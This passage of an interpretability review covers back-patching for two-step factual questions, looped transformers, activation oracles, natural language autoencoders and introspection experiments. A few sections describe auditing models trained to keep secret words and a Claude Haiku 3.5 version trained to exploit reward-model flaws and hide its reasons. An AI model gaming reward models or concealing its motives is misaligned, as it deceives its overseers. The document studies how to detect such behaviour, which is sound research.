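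Even when the bridge can be read from a state, the model may not use it to answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with questions that go from a city to its country to that country's capital. It swapped only the part of the city's state that distinguishes countries, after removing what the city's name alone would reveal. At layers 8 to 16, this worked in 79 percent of 1,038 pairs, compared with 85 percent for swapping the whole state and 0 percent for swapping a random part of equal size. The model therefore does seem to use the country it has worked out at the city's token. At the final position, swapping the whole state had almost no effect through layer 20 and a complete effect at layer 24, by which point the model had found the capital.

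### Back-patching

If the bridge appears only after the layers that could use it, moving it back to those layers should help. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching. They run the question once and save the state at one token. Then they run the same question again, replace that token's state at an earlier layer with the saved one, and run the remaining layers. In a 32-layer model, moving a state from layer 20 to layer 5 gives it 20 + 27 = 47 layers of processing without any new weights. Because both runs use the same prompt, the rest of the prompt doesn't bias the answer toward a different question.

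Biran and colleagues applied this to the failures in separate experiments at "Imagine" and at "is". The last column gives the number of ways to choose a source layer and an earlier target layer.

| Model | Rescued at "Imagine" | Rescued at "is" | Possible layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.0% | 42.5% | 496 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32.4% | 36.1% | 780 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.8% | 47.2% | 496 |
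| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.3% | 57.8% | 3,160 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3% | 56.4% | 496 |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2% | 61.8% | 630 |

In LLaMA 2 13B, states from lower source layers worked best at "Imagine". Patching into late target layers there corrected no answers, as expected for a token before the final position. At "is", the best combination was a high source layer and a low target layer.

This is the opposite of the claim that patches work better at later target layers. A later source layer, which gives the state more processing before the patch, helps at "is" but not at "Imagine". *Auto-Patching* kept the source five layers above the target and found that accuracy on two-step questions peaked with source layers around 10 to 12, then declined. In a second test, accuracy at first rose as the distance between the two layers grew, which also increased the total processing. The decline at higher source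 layers matches the weaker results for late states in the Patchscopes attribute task.

### How many rescues are accidental?

Biran and colleagues count a question as rescued if any pair of source and target layers produces the right answer. The Patchscopes attribute task had a similar rule, but with 28 attempts instead of at least 496. If each of 496 pairs had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer, 39 percent of failures would be rescued. The number of pairs doesn't explain the differences between models, since LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than the 7B model but a lower success rate. But the rule makes it hard to tell how much of the 32 to 66 percent comes from giving the bridge another pass through the layers.

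Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved the correct answer on 100 percent of the questions the model had already answered correctly. Under the same rule, this requires only one harmless pair of layers per question, so it doesn't show that any particular pair is safe to use.

A patched model could produce "Yoko Ono" by accident. In 33 to 65 percent of failures, Patchscopes could already read the correct answer at the final position. If "Yoko Ono" is the second-ranked answer, a patch can correct the output just by weakening the wrong answer ranked first.

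A useful control would be to repeat the whole search with states from unrelated questions, or with random vectors of the same length, and count how often these produce the right answer. Another would be to choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and test it on the other half. Biran and colleagues report neither control. They say back-patching isn't yet a practical method because only some pairs of layers work.

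The experiment closest to these controls uses weekday arithmetic. In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) tried 78 layer pairs at the final position in the 36-layer model SmolLM3-3B, then retested the two best pairs, including on new questions. Each patch was compared with a control patch that used the state from a question with a different answer. Moving the state from layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control by 2.8 to 8.6 percentage points across the runs. For moving it from layer 19 to layer 10, the results ranged from 1.0 point worse than the control to 8.8 points better.

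Serval concludes that effects of this size do not reliably show where the second step happens. That seems right, though the patch from 16 to 13 came out ahead every time. In the two runs with reported accuracies, the patched model got 33 to 40 percent of questions right, compared with about 36 percent on such questions without the patch. A fixed pair of layers may therefore have little practical value even if the effect is real. Weekday arithmetic could differ from factual recall, so someone should still run these controls on Biran and colleagues' questions.

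*Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares back-patching with another repair in vision-language models, where the first step is recognizing what a picture shows. Its random baseline randomizes the token position for the other repair, so it doesn't measure how often a search over layers succeeds by chance.

### Repairs that reroute the bridge

The Patchscopes paper describes a related fix that moves the bridge to a different token. For the song question, the source prompt would be "the performer of Imagine" and the target prompt "The spouse of", and neither prompt can attend to the other. The state from the end of the source prompt replaces the one at the end of the target prompt, so the model can treat it as the name of the person whose spouse it should find.

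Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 two-step questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B knew both facts. The model answered 50 percent correctly with the repair (23 questions), compared with 19.57 percent unaided (9 questions) and 35.71 percent when they added "Let's think step by step". The step-by-step figure doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 46, so it presumably comes from a slightly different set of questions.

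This comparison gives the repair an advantage. Ghandeharioun and colleagues again counted a question as correct if any pair of layers worked, which gives a 40-layer model 1,600 chances, while each baseline had one. They also limited every method to 20 tokens, which is very few for step-by-step reasoning. They present the repair as a proof of concept that relies on knowing how the question divides into steps.

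*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) gives a different explanation for why models fail. It studies the reverse word order, which for the song would be "Imagine's performer's spouse is". The model processes "performer" before "spouse", so the state at "performer" is identical to the one in "Imagine's performer is", where the right answer is John Lennon. Its upper layers therefore favor "John Lennon" as the next words.

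On 568 questions in which all the entities are people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", Llama-2-7B gave the right answer to 52.3 percent, named the bridge (Mozart's mother) in 42.4 percent, and named Mozart's own spouse in the other 5.3 percent. When the model named the bridge, the final prediction relied more heavily on the upper-layer state at the first relation word. Extracting this state around layer 28 directly raises the bridge's score. The bridge is easy to extract in these failures, but the remaining layers, 28 to 31, do too little processing to replace it with the answer.

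Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer attend to hidden states from higher layers at other positions. Ordinary attention in layer 8 can only read states from layer 7. With back attention, a low layer at "is" could read Lennon from a high layer at "performer", leaving most of the layers to find his spouse. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer trained with back attention was as accurate as an ordinary two-layer one. Adding back attention to four pretrained language models also improved their accuracy on five reasoning datasets. The model learns what to read from the higher layers, so unlike with back-patching, nobody has to find a working pair of layers for each question.

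### Answers that appear before the bridge

All of these repairs assume that the bridge comes before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this order on questions with two, three and four steps. It used the same Patchscopes readout as Biran and colleagues, in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and kept only questions where the model got both the full question and each individual fact right. The table shows the average first layer at which each entity became readable in Llama 3 8B, and how often the answer came before the first bridge in individual questions.

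| Steps | First bridge at the subject token | Final answer at the last token | Answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

Liu and colleagues call it layer-order inversion when the answer appears at an earlier layer than a bridge. On average, the answer appears before the first bridge only in four-step questions, and in GPT-J not even then. In three-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer appears before the second bridge. But the answer came first in more than a third of the individual two-step questions where both entities were readable. The bridge at layer 9 and the answer at layer 16 are therefore averages, and many questions don't follow that order.

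Some of the early answers are probably accidental. States from early layers often make the model name a common country or city, which may happen to be the answer. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90 percent of descriptions least similar to the question, the average reversal at four steps shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the filter. Unlike Biran and colleagues, they also didn't remove shortcut questions. The last words of a long question can narrow down the answer considerably, even without the earlier steps.

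Liu and colleagues think that models routinely do something like this: early layers at the last token recall likely answers from the context while processing at the subject token works through the chain, and later attention layers extract the best-supported answer. To test whether the early recall matters, they replaced individual states with corrupted versions. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting the subject token. In Llama 3 8B it did much less damage, so the early answer may have little influence there, even though the inversion is clearer in that model.

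This account also offers another explanation for back-patching. According to Liu and colleagues, inserting a late state into an early layer strengthens the early recall of the answer, so back-patching could help without giving the second lookup more time. To separate the two explanations, one could back-patch only failures in which the source state reveals Lennon but not Yoko Ono. If this still corrected more of them than patching in a control state did, the layers after the patch would probably be supplying the second fact.

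### Running the same layers again

Back-patching reruns part of the network with one changed state, whereas a looped transformer is designed to rerun its layers for every token. It feeds the last layer's output back into the first, and the same weights process it again. Researchers can then measure how accuracy changes with the number of passes, without searching for a pair of layers to patch between.

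Kohli and colleagues trained small looped models from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and a set of two-step questions. They kept 5 percent of the facts out of all two-step training questions, then tested whether the models could combine these facts after learning them only individually. A four-layer model failed completely with one pass but began to succeed with two. With four passes, it reached its final accuracy after about 2,000 rounds of training, compared with 7,000 for two passes.

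The most informative comparison is with an ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers. It never learned to combine the held-out facts, even though the bridge was readable in its states. Training didn't push its upper layers to store those facts, because no training question required them for a second step. Both models put the state through eight layers, so the number of transformations can't explain the difference. The looped model does better because its second pass runs the bridge through the layers that store the second fact.

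More passes also helped with longer chains, up to a point. A model trained with eight passes learned to answer questions of up to 16 steps, and could answer questions of up to 24 steps when it ran more passes at test time. With still more passes, the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor shrank, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. Two other studies also found benefits on synthetic questions. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), models with more passes learned three-step questions faster and answered them better. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), two passes made it possible to answer two-step questions, but accuracy stayed far from perfect, especially on unfamiliar combinations.

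The gain can also be large in pretrained models. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) studied two versions of Ouro, a looped language model that runs its layers four times and can answer after each pass. Their prompts contain the facts, such as which box Bob has and what color each box contains, followed by the question "What color is in Bob's box?"

| Model | Layers per pass | Accuracy after pass 1 | Accuracy after pass 3 |
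|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 58.3% | 93.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 65.3% | 99.5% |

Both models answered nearly all the one-step questions correctly after the first pass, so the later passes mainly help with combining facts. Mu and Wang then inserted the attention queries from pass 3 into pass 1, at the final position and the same layer and head. Among questions that the model normally gets right by pass 3, this corrected 90 percent of the smaller model's first-pass errors and 97 percent of the larger one's. Queries from a different question corrected only 24 and 21 percent, about the same as guessing among four colors.

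This experiment has the kind of control that back-patching lacks, and Mu and Wang fixed the setting in advance. However, it replaces the queries in every layer, so it doesn't show that one late state is enough. Replacing queries also worked less well on natural two-step questions. In the larger model, queries from the same question corrected 34 percent of errors, compared with 19 percent for queries from another question. The smaller model showed no clear benefit on these questions. In two non-looped models, moving queries from deeper layers to earlier ones gained at most 8.9 points over the control, though these moves covered no more than 16 layers.

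The gain from extra passes also depends on their order. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports that running layers 9 to 17 of a 28-layer model four times as a block raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems from 69.95 to 78.70 percent. Repeating each layer before moving to the next gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points for the same number of layer applications.

Repeating layers can sometimes improve an ordinary model without retraining, but only for certain layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that repeating layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B improved accuracy on a set of exam questions, while repeating blocks that spanned layer 6 made accuracy collapse. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) moved a seven-layer loop through the same model and found that some placements destroyed its performance. In *From Growing to Looping*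 (2026), the best blocks to repeat were also in the middle, usually layers 8 to 11 or 12 to 15 of 24.

These failures suggest that early layers often can't use later layers' output because of its format. Back-patching can still succeed because it replaces the state at only one token and needs only one of several hundred layer pairs to work.

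## Having a model describe a hidden state in words

Patchscopes uses an ordinary model to describe a hidden state in words. When this fails, the state may lack the information, or the model may never have learned to interpret such input. Researchers have since trained language models specifically to answer questions about a hidden state or to write an open-ended description of it.

These trained readers usually take a state from the middle of a network or about two-thirds of the way up. They insert it at or near the input of a second network, which then processes it through almost all of its layers. This processing lets them extract far more information from the state than a probe or a lens can, but it also makes them more able to guess instead of relying on the state.

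### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes hidden states as input alongside text and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model whose states it will read. With the three open models, the method works like this:

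1. Run the original model on a text and save the hidden states at one or more tokens after the source layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the number of the source layer, contains one "?" per saved state, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle through its first two layers and add each saved state to the state at its "?".
4. Run the remaining layers and let the oracle write its answer.

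If *h* is the oracle's own state at the "?" and *v* is the saved state, the new state is

*h*(new) = *h* + |*h*| · *v*/|*v*|

The saved state keeps its direction but is rescaled to the length of the state already there. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing *h* entirely, but during training the placeholder's own state then grew by a factor of up to 100,000 before it reached the insertion point, so they switched to adding the saved state to *h*.

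The training set has about a million examples. In most of them, the oracle predicts the words that came before or after the tokens the states were taken from. In others, it answers yes/no questions about a text, for example about its sentiment or tense, or questions about the instructions a chatbot was following. Equal numbers of states come from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way up the model.

The researchers also tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had not been trained on states from any fine-tuned model.

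### Natural language autoencoders

To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, but nobody knows the full contents of a hidden state. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* addresses this by having a second model try to rebuild the state from a description. The description counts as good if the rebuilt state is accurate.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs for three Claude models. Both halves start as copies of the model under study. One round of training has four steps:

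1. Run the original model on a text, save the state *h* at one token after source layer ℓ, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give the first copy, the verbalizer, a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A scaled-up version of *h* takes the place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer writes a description of at most about 500 tokens.
3. Give the description alone to the second copy, the reconstructor, which has only the first ℓ layers. A trained linear map turns its state at the last token into a guess, *ĥ*.
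4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance |*h* − *ĥ*|², and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer write descriptions that lead to smaller distances.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

where *h̄* is the average state. A reconstructor that always guessed the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30 percent of what guessing the average would give.

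The untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense when given a state from layer ℓ as a token embedding, because it had never received such an input. It already had its full depth available, so it needed to learn the format, not use more layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

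The number of layers after the insertion may also overstate how much processing the state gets. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the state vector to be much longer than a normal embedding. They suspect that this lets it pass through the verbalizer's early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that can read it, though they haven't studied this carefully. If they are right, the early layers barely process the state, as with the very long vectors in the prompt compression experiments.

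### Where researchers take the state from and where they put it

The released autoencoders for open models all read a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses these autoencoders. The autoencoder that Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained for Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* also reads a layer about two-thirds of the way up.

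| Reader | Model | Source layer | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Three open models | 25, 50 and 75% in training, 50% in the main tests | After layer 2 |
| Autoencoder | Three Claude models | About 67% | Token embedding |
| Autoencoder | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | Token embedding |
| Autoencoder | Gemma-3-12B | 32 of 48 | Token embedding |
| Autoencoder | Gemma-3-27B | 41 of 62 | Token embedding |
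| Autoencoder | Llama-3.3-70B | 53 of 80 | Token embedding |
| Autoencoder | Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | Token embedding |

In the Qwen3-8B autoencoder, a state passes through 24 layers before the patch and up to 36 afterward, so as many as 60 layers precede the first word of the description. These depths are design choices, and only comparisons between layers can show whether they are good.

The comparisons of target layers cover a very narrow range. Karvonen and colleagues tried inserting states after the first layer and after the second. In Llama-3.3-70B, the first layer gave results 1 to 11 percent lower on all three tests they ran with this model. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the choice made no significant difference to the training loss, and the researchers didn't compare test results.

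In June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the two styles of insertion on Qwen3-8B in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Every run that replaced the token embedding, as the autoencoders do, performed significantly worse than runs that added the state after the second layer. They think the first layer uses a different format from the rest. The residual stream there points in a very different direction than it does elsewhere, whereas from the next layer on, neighboring layers resemble each other. If so, a state from the middle of the network would fit in better after the second layer than at the input.

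Bauer and colleagues say they ran no formal ablation, meaning an experiment that changes only this one factor. Their runs also differed in whether they added or replaced the state and in how they scaled it. The scaling alone could matter, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their verbalizer sensitive to it. Moving the insertion from the embedding to layer 2 removes only 2 of 36 layers, so the result is weak evidence about how much processing a state needs after the patch. A difference in format would explain the result much better. Training can apparently overcome this difference, because the autoencoders work despite inserting states at the embedding.

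None of the comparisons here tests inserting a state into the middle or upper half of a trained reader, so the evidence for inserting it early comes mostly from the Patchscopes and prompt compression results.

### Which source layers are easiest to read

When Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on yes/no questions about a text, states from 25, 33, 50, 66 and 75 percent of the way up the model all worked well, but states from 0 and 10 percent did much worse. This seems to support the idea that a state needs processing before it becomes readable.

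There are two other explanations. The oracles weren't trained on such early states, so they may have failed because the format was unfamiliar. They also had to answer from a single state near the end of the text. In the first few layers, attention has had little opportunity to move information from the rest of the text to that token, so even a perfect oracle might not be able to tell what an article is about. Testing an oracle that was trained on early states and given the states of every token would help to show whether anything else is missing.

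On the secret-keeping tests, the oracles did worse with states from 75 percent of the way up the model than with states from 50 percent, for all three kinds of secret. They had trained equally on both depths, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain why more processing before the patch made the secrets harder to read.

The best layer seems to depend on the task. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on different layers of Qwen3-8B, with the same amount of training for each, and scored them on a new set of tests. Performance peaked at layer 22 of 36, about 62 percent of the way through the model. Layer 22 beat layer 18 by only 0.025, on a scale where chance is 0 and the original recipe scored 0.244. Giving the oracle the states from layers 21 to 25 together helped more than switching to any other single layer.

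An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives a more specific example of what can disappear. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. It did things such as adding chocolate to recipes, and it concealed why.

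An autoencoder trained just below the midpoint of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias, and sometimes even the Oxford study. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way up often mentioned the individual habits but never the general idea behind them. An earlier study of the same model, using a different method, also failed to find the general idea at later layers. One possible reason is that late states mostly represent the answer the model is about to give, which would include the chocolate in a recipe but not the reason for adding it.

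In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing reported a result that is even harder to reconcile with a simple rule that later states are more readable. They trained their basic autoencoder for Qwen3-8B only on states from layer 24, then gave it states from other layers of models with a secret word. For six of the words ("snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag"), it revealed the secret more reliably from an early-layer state than from a layer-24 state, even though the early state had received less processing.

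They got a similar result with concepts they added to the hidden states at layer 12. The autoencoder named these more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. This is less surprising, since a state at layer 12 contains the full added vector, before later layers can change it. The six secret words are a selection, so they show that early states can be easier to read, but not how often this happens.

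In response, Bazzani and Mossing built a version whose verbalizer receives 28 states from the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer-24 state, because rebuilding more layers brought no benefit. The new version was better than the basic one at finding the six words and the added concepts, and did at least about as well on the other tests. The extra layers would have been redundant if a late state contained everything useful from the earlier ones in a more readable form. Because the new version adds layers both above and below 24, its gains alone don't show which layers helped. Together with the single-layer results, the gains suggest that different information is easiest to read at different layers.

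### How much the reader guesses

As with Patchscopes, a correct description may come from the reader model's own knowledge or from text it recovers from the state. This can make comparisons between layers misleading, because a reader model that guesses well could make an early state look fully processed.

One safeguard is to use facts that the reader can't know. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, with randomly assigned hobbies and favorite foods. They ran a fine-tuned model on a prompt containing only a person's name and asked an oracle about that person. The oracle had trained on the model as it was before fine-tuning. For the open models, it answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 5 percent for an untrained reader. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35 percent correctly. The additional correct answers must have come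 from the states, although the oracle failed to recover most of the facts.

The audit of the reward-model exploiter lacks this safeguard. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. The difference between layers is still informative. If the verbalizer had only been repeating what it had already learned, the version trained on later states should also have mentioned reward models, assuming it started from the same copy.

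Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined hidden states into new ones that came from no text. For analogies such as Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq, they added the states for "Greece" and "Baghdad" and subtracted the state for "Athens". Across four models, descriptions of the combined state named the fourth word (here, "Iraq") 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when descriptions of the third word's state alone never named the fourth word, descriptions of the combined state named it 77 to 82 percent of the time.

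This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer only associates from a single word. It could still infer part of the answer itself. A vector that represents Baghdad and the general idea of a country would be enough for a language model to infer Iraq.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, giving it either the text or descriptions of a few hidden states. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate with the descriptions. The descriptions can't have helped only by recovering the text, because the text alone gave worse answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text than Qwen3-8B did, so the clues were in the text. The autoencoder seems to have turned information that Qwen3-8B could not report into a form it could report.

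Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a different objection, about what the training rewards. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they argue that a description can identify the right state while giving a false account of what the state does. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the state, leaving out the second would not change the reconstruction score, and a false second claim would lower the score only as far as its wording changed the reconstruction.

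Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some of the evidence themselves. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score that rewards closeness instead of truth would produce this order. The share of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training, while reconstruction improved. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, extended training made the descriptions worse at revealing how the model solved math problems and when a book was written.

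Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded that a verbalizer can infer things that the state doesn't encode. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking the findings by other means. In one such check, they edited the description of a state in Claude Opus 4.6, changing a "reward" for even numbers to a "penalty". They reconstructed a state from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's state. The model then gave more odd numbers, as the user had requested. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits can change the model's behavior, but they note that the verification came from that change, not from the reconstruction score.

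They are right, and this limits what a description can prove about a model's motives. It is less of a problem for comparing layers, which usually means testing whether a reader can recover a known fact, such as a secret word, more often from one state than from another.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a state represents a concept and whether an oracle can express it. If an oracle doesn't report a concept at some layer, the state there may still represent that concept, and the oracle may be unable to express it.

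### Asking the model about its own states

Researchers can also skip the trained reader and ask a model about a change in its own hidden states. They compute a vector for a concept, for example by averaging the states for one word and subtracting the average for many other words. They add this vector at a chosen target layer while the model reads a prompt, then ask the model to describe any change. The text stays the same, so the model can only answer correctly if the change reaches the part of the network that produces the answer. The target layer matters because a later injection leaves fewer layers to process the change.

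Lindsey (2025) tried this with Claude models. At the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials. Later studies raised doubts about what such successes mean. According to Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Hahami and colleagues found that an injection can simply make Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say yes, and that the model is sensitive to injections only in early layers.

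Asking the model where the change happened avoids the problem with yes/no answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the model's state at every word of one of them. The vector was four times as long as a typical state at the injection layer. The model had to say which sentence had been altered, so chance is 11.1 percent. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the model's state at the final position, after layer 24 of 64. Rubin and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 0 is the output of the first layer.

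| Injection layer | Model's answer | Probe at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 37.7% | 83.1% |

The model scored best with injection at layer 0, the earliest of the five layers they tried between 0 and 48. An early injection gives attention more layers to carry the change to the final position. This result is the opposite of the claim that later target layers work better, and it differs from Lindsey's peak at two-thirds of the way through the model. The tasks differ enough to explain the disagreement. To locate a change, the model only has to detect that something is wrong with a sentence, and a vector four times as long as the state should disturb it badly. To name a concept, the later layers have to recognize the vector's content, which may work best near the depth where the model normally represents such concepts.

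At layer 6, the probe still found the right sentence 83.1 percent of the time, although the model usually answered incorrectly. Most of the information had reached the final position in a form a linear probe could read, but the model did not use it. The same gap appears early in training. After 8.4 billion tokens, with the injection at layer 0, the probe reached 98.3 percent accuracy while the model was still guessing, with 11.1 percent accuracy.

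Rubin and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They injected vectors at layer 6, without any question in the prompt, and read the states at later, unaltered tokens. With the strongest injection, eight times the typical length, a probe identified the sentence 31.5 percent of the time right after the list and 21.5 percent after another 256 tokens. Without an injection, it scored about 11 percent. Attention with random weights evidently spreads traces of a change to later positions, so finding such a trace with a probe after many layers isn't evidence that those layers did any useful interpretation.

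The probes didn't generalize well. Those trained in random networks fell to chance when Rubin and colleagues removed the sentence numbers, although this also shortened the text. The trained model's results in the same experiment are hard to interpret because its probe scored above chance even without an injection. The control still shows that it takes little processing to make the location of a large disturbance readable.

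To test whether models can name what was injected, Ferrara added a vector for pain at a middle layer, such as layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, while the models worked on neutral tasks. He then asked them whether anything had changed and offered pain, sadness and fear among the answers. Qwen2.5-32B didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials. The smaller models almost never named it, and did so no more often than when they were shown only the text they had written under the vector's influence.

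A linear probe in the upper layers, at the position where the answers began, distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, so the information was available there. Ferrara then trained small additions to the attention weights of four of the five model versions, using 80 tasks. On 40 new tasks, these models reported the injected state correctly every time. The training didn't change the number of layers after the injection, so a lack of remaining layers can't explain why the models failed to report the state before. However, the skill barely carried over to vectors that were not part of the training.

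Changing the injection layer didn't solve the problem either. In a smaller test, Ferrara added the pain vector at the token from which the model gives its answer, after each of seven layers. At the best layer and strength, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 5 of 60 trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 1 of 60. Injecting at an early layer shifted forced choices between two options toward sadness, joy and topics such as music, but not toward pain. The target layer therefore affects what a model reports for some concepts, but a model may not name others at any layer tested, even when a simple probe can read them from its states.

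## What later layers do to an inserted state

If early patches fail because later layers undo them, the inserted change should shrink as it passes through the network. Most patching experiments measure only the output, so they can't distinguish a change that faded before the last layer from one that reached it and had no effect. A few studies have followed the change from layer to layer, and in several of them it does fade, but it is less clear that later layers correct it.

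Later layers can't be correcting every early change. When two prompts differ in one token, replacing that token's layer 0 state with the one from the other prompt changes the output to the other prompt's output, even though every layer could still undo the swap.

### Following a change through the layers

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) tracked a change in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small tiles and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The model has 12 layers and was trained only to classify images, but linear probes can use its hidden states to estimate how far each tile is from the camera. The probe's weights at each layer define a direction for distance.

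Sanghavi took 20 pairs of images with very different distances and replaced only the component along this direction with its value from the other image in the pair. The score is how far the probe readings in later layers move toward the other image's distances, relative to the shift at the patched layer.

| Patched layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
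| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | – | – | 0.483 |

Changes last longest when they are made in the middle layers. A patch at layer 8 keeps 76 percent of its effect one layer later, while a patch at layer 1 keeps only 12 percent and a patch at layer 11 keeps less than half. The last column resembles the claim about later layers because later patches have more effect at the end of the network, but this doesn't mean that their effects last longer.

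Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly recomputes distance from the rest of the state. This is plausible because the patch changes one direction out of 768 and leaves the other 767 describing the original image. It would also explain why a token swap at layer 0 has a different effect, because the swap leaves nothing in the prompt that the model could use to recover the old token.

However, every layer has its own probe, and the probes may use different directions. Even if no layer responded to the patch, so that the residual stream still contained the whole change one layer later, the next probe would register only 12 percent of it if its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the first. This is a particular concern for early layers, where the probes are poor. At layer 3, the average error was 1.08 meters, about the same as the best result from a network with random weights, so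 the direction at layer 1 may have little to do with distance. Measuring the change along the original direction at every later layer would show whether it really faded. Sanghavi also didn't test whether the patches affected the model's classifications.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate from 0 to 10 how happy or sad the story was after each sentence. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings, then added the probe weights to the hidden states as steering vectors to change the ratings. When they added the happiness vector only at layer 8, probes detected the change there, but it disappeared within a few layers and the ratings stayed the same. Adding vectors at every layer from 7 to 14 did change the ratings. They attribute the difference to later layers correcting the intervention.

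Another result in the same study weakens this explanation. Steering with the difference between the average states of two contrasting sets of texts worked at a single layer. If later layers corrected any unusual change, this vector should have failed too. The probe's direction may have failed because later layers barely use it, since a probe only has to predict the rating. Steering at eight layers also adds eight vectors instead of one, so a single vector eight times as long would have been a useful comparison.

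### Recovering through the text

A model can also recover from steering by correcting itself in the text it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain topics while adding a vector for an unrelated topic at every token. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while the vector pushed it toward body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability. It recovered this way in 3.8 percent of responses, compared with less than 1 percent for four smaller models.

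The vectors came from layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues added them at layer 33, where the recoveries were easier to interpret. They suggest that adding a vector earlier leaves more layers to process and possibly correct the change. In Gemma-2-27B, they tried layers 22 and 34 and chose layer 22 because it produced more recoveries. They acknowledge that they picked the layers after seeing the results, so these comparisons are only weak evidence that early changes are easier to undo.

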